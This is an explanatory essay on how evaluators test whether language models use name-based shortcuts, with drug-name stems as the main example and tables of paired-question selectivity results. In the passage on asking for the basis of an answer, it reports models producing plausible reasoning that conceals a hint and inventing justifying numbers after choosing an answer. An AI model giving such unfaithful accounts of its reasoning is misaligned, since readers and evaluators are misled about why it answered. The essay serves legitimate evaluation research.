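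Here, failing to take a shortcut counts against a model, and so does finding one where none exists. When asked whether problems had a quick solution, GPT-4o-mini said yes to every one, including those that had none. A model can make the same mistakes with drug names, by failing to use *-olol* or by inferring a drug class from *-ox* when the name supports no conclusion.

One *SenseMath* problem asks for 70 × 16 and offers 1,123, 1,119, 1,121 and 1,120 as answers. A multiple of 70 must end in 0, so only 1,120 can be right. Zhuang and colleagues count spotting this as good number sense. A teacher testing whether a pupil can multiply would call the question badly written, because the pupil can answer it without multiplying.

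### Three complaints under one label

When evaluators call form-based inference a shortcut, they may be making any of three complaints:

- **Unreliable inference.** The form doesn't support the conclusion, or better evidence contradicts it. A reader who takes *Scilla peruviana* for a Peruvian plant makes this mistake.
- **Poor measurement.** The inference is sound, but the test was supposed to measure something else. The species questions in TaxoGlimpse have this fault, because the genus is the first word of the species name.
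- **Hidden guess.** The model presents a conclusion from the name as if it remembered a fact about the thing.

These complaints call for different remedies. The model needs to reason better when its inference is unreliable, and the evaluator needs to write a better question when the measurement is poor. A hidden guess may mislead readers even when it is correct. If a model has only the name's ending to go on and states flatly that landiolol is a beta blocker, the inference is sound and the answer is right, but readers will trust it more than they should.

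Some definitions combine the complaints. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines "shortcut reasoning" as exploiting a hint or loophole to reach an answer while still producing a plausible chain of reasoning. If the chain of reasoning disclosed that the model used the hint, this definition wouldn't apply, even though the inference would be the same.

The following tests each address one complaint:

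| Test | Complaint | A sound reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Change something irrelevant | unreliable inference | gives the same answer |
| Give evidence against the name (override test) | unreliable inference | changes the answer |
| Ask for facts beyond the class | poor measurement | answers only if it knows the drug |
| Allow "I do not know this drug" | hidden guess | uses this answer when it applies |
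| Ask for the basis of the answer | hidden guess | mentions the ending |

### Changing what should not matter

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests from sensitivity tests. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, and a sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse it.

Tanaka and colleagues built an invariance test for software that predicts which of several search algorithms will do best on a problem. Some of these algorithms only compare values to see which is smaller, so they behave the same when the values are rescaled unevenly without changing their order. The prediction should therefore stay the same too. But under this rescaling, the score of a model that used all the available features fell from 0.85 to 0.23, where 1 is perfect. A model restricted to features that the rescaling cannot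 alter stayed at 0.45.

This test is convincing because the change provably doesn't affect the correct answer. Evaluators using drug questions can also make changes that shouldn't matter, such as shuffling the answer options or writing *vinCRIStine* for *vincristine*. But the stem is evidence about the drug's class, so a model's answer can reasonably change when the stem is replaced.

### Override tests

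An override test gives a model direct evidence against what a name suggests and checks whether its answer changes. For example, a tester might put false names on a program whose purpose is clear from its code. Such tests can mislead if they only include cases where the name is wrong.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a question that spread online in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. A model that answers "drive" may have understood this, or it may always favour driving. To find out, an evaluator can ask about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking is fine.

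The researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions like this, with a hidden requirement in one version and a small edit that removed it in the other. They subtracted how often a model made the more demanding choice (here, driving) without the requirement from how often it did so with it. The difference, which they call *selectivity*, is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always gives the same answer. These are the results for four of the ten models and for people:

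| | Demanding choice when required | Demanding choice when not required | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the questions with the requirement but fourth on the pairs. A prompt that had raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on a different, one-sided test didn't improve the model's selectivity. The figure for people is slightly inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep.

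An override test for drug names also needs pairs. An evaluator could invent the name *dimiparib* and tell the model that laboratory tests found no effect on PARP, the enzyme that -parib drugs block. In the second version, the tests found no effect on an unrelated enzyme. The evaluator then asks whether dimiparib probably blocks PARP. The sound answer is "no" in the first version and "probably" in the second. A model that rejects every inference from a name would get only the first version right, and a model that always follows the stem would get only the second right, so both would have a selectivity of 0.

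Invented names are useful here because the model cannot answer from memory. But the evidence has to be strong enough to outweigh the name. If the prompt mentions only one odd result from an unknown laboratory, a model that still relies on the official stem may be reasoning well.

### Asking for more than the class

To test what a model has learned about individual drugs, evaluators should ask for facts that the stem cannot provide, such as landiolol's half-life of about four minutes. Asking whether metoprolol comes as tablets is a poor test, because anyone who recognises a beta blocker will guess that it does. The best questions concern facts that set a drug apart from others in its class, like the antihistamine effect of antazoline.

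Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking how well a simple method that lacks the intended ability does on the test. For drug questions, the evaluator could write a program that uses only the WHO's list of drug-name stems. If the program scores 90%, a model's score of 92% is little evidence of medical knowledge.

Switching to a test set from another source may not be enough to reveal a shortcut. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked models that find answers in a text, both by accuracy on test sets from various sources and by how little the models relied on five known shortcuts. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones, agreement was 0.70 for test questions from the same source as the training data, but only 0.25 and 0.09 for two of the outside sets, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions.

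One reason is that different collections can contain the same shortcuts. Models that Štefánik and colleagues trained on the outside sets relied on many of the same cues. A second list of generic drug names would be an extreme case, because WHO uses the same set of stems for all generic names.

### Letting a model admit a guess

The multiple-choice test in *What's in a Name?* offered "non-existent drug" as an answer, but not "I do not know this drug". Few pharmacists know all of the thousands of generic names, so one who has never heard of *dimicillin* can honestly say that she doesn't know it, but she has little basis for saying that it doesn't exist. A fairer test would include the missing answer and another such as "probably a penicillin, judging by the name". A model that still picked the plain definition would be passing over a more honest answer.

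Evaluators can also ask a model how it reached its answer, but the reply is weak evidence by itself. Lehmann and colleagues read some of the reasoning that Qwen3 models wrote before comparing two items. In many cases the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. Evaluators therefore need to compare the explanation with what happens when they change the name. If the answer changes with the stem but the explanation never mentions the stem, the explanation is incomplete.

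In a related check, *When Confidence Rises Too Early* classifies a model's reasoning as a shortcut if the model answers correctly with a hint and incorrectly without it. This works for a mathematics problem, which a solver can work out without the hint, but not for the name of a rare drug. Without its stem, *landiolol* is just *landi-*, and nobody could say what that means.

### What a guess is worth

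Whether a model should accept an unfamiliar name depends on how likely the name is to be real and on what a mistake costs. Suppose that treating a real drug as real earns 1 point, treating an invented one as real costs 4, and abstaining scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the name is real, accepting it earns on average

$$p \times 1 - (1 - p) \times 4 = 5p - 4$$

This is positive only if *p* is above 80%. In a pharmacy where, say, 95% of the names are real, a model that can't tell real names from invented ones gains 0.75 points per name on average by accepting them all. In an experiment where half the names are invented, it loses 1.5 points per name on average by doing so and should abstain.

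Knowledge of particular drugs helps in both settings. Suppose the model recognises 60% of the real names and none of the invented ones. If 95 out of 100 names are real, it recognises 57. Of the other 43, 38 (88%) are real, so it should accept all 43 as well. If only 50 of the 100 are real, it recognises 30, and only 20 of the other 70 are real, so it should accept the names it recognises and abstain on the rest.

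A model can only adapt in this way if it has some information about the mix of real and invented names. An evaluator who makes half the names on a list invented, without warning, is partly testing whether the model guards against invented names unprompted. Running the test twice, with and without a note that some of the names are invented, would be more informative because it would show whether the note makes the model more careful. GPT-4o became more careful when Omar and colleagues added a line of caution to their fictional patient notes.

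The payoffs also show why it helps to label a guess honestly. Suppose the answer "probably a beta blocker, judging by the name, but please check" earns 0.6 points if the drug is real, because it is less convenient than a plain answer, and loses only 0.5 if it isn't, because the reader will probably check. This labelled guess beats abstaining once *p* is above about 45%, and a plain answer becomes the best choice only above about 90%. A model that can only accept or abstain has no really good option between those values.

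### Strict labels in medicine

An evaluator who shares the safety concerns in *What's in a Name?* might call any answer that relies on a stem a shortcut, however reliable the stem is. Developers often don't know who will use a model or which names they will enter. A dishonest seller could also give a fake medicine a name with an official ending, and a model that relies on the ending would help make the medicine seem credible.

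These are good reasons for caution, but the payoff calculation can already account for them. If accepting an invented drug loses 99 points instead of 4, a model should accept a name only when the chance that it is real exceeds 99%. Even if 95% of the names are real, accepting them all would lose an average of 4 points per name. The stem is as informative as before, but a plain answer requires more evidence.

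Abstaining can be dangerous too. A doctor may have an unconscious patient with a very slow pulse and a box of tablets whose unfamiliar generic name ends in -olol. If told that these are probably beta blockers, the doctor can start preparing to treat an overdose while a colleague looks up the name. If abstaining loses 2 points here, accepting what the name suggests is the better choice under the original payoffs whenever *p* is above 40%.

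A strict label could also lead developers to the wrong remedy. If they trained a model to ignore stems, it might no longer flag a prescription for a supposed painkiller with a name ending in -olol. Requiring the model to find a drug in a reliable source before giving a dose would avoid this problem.
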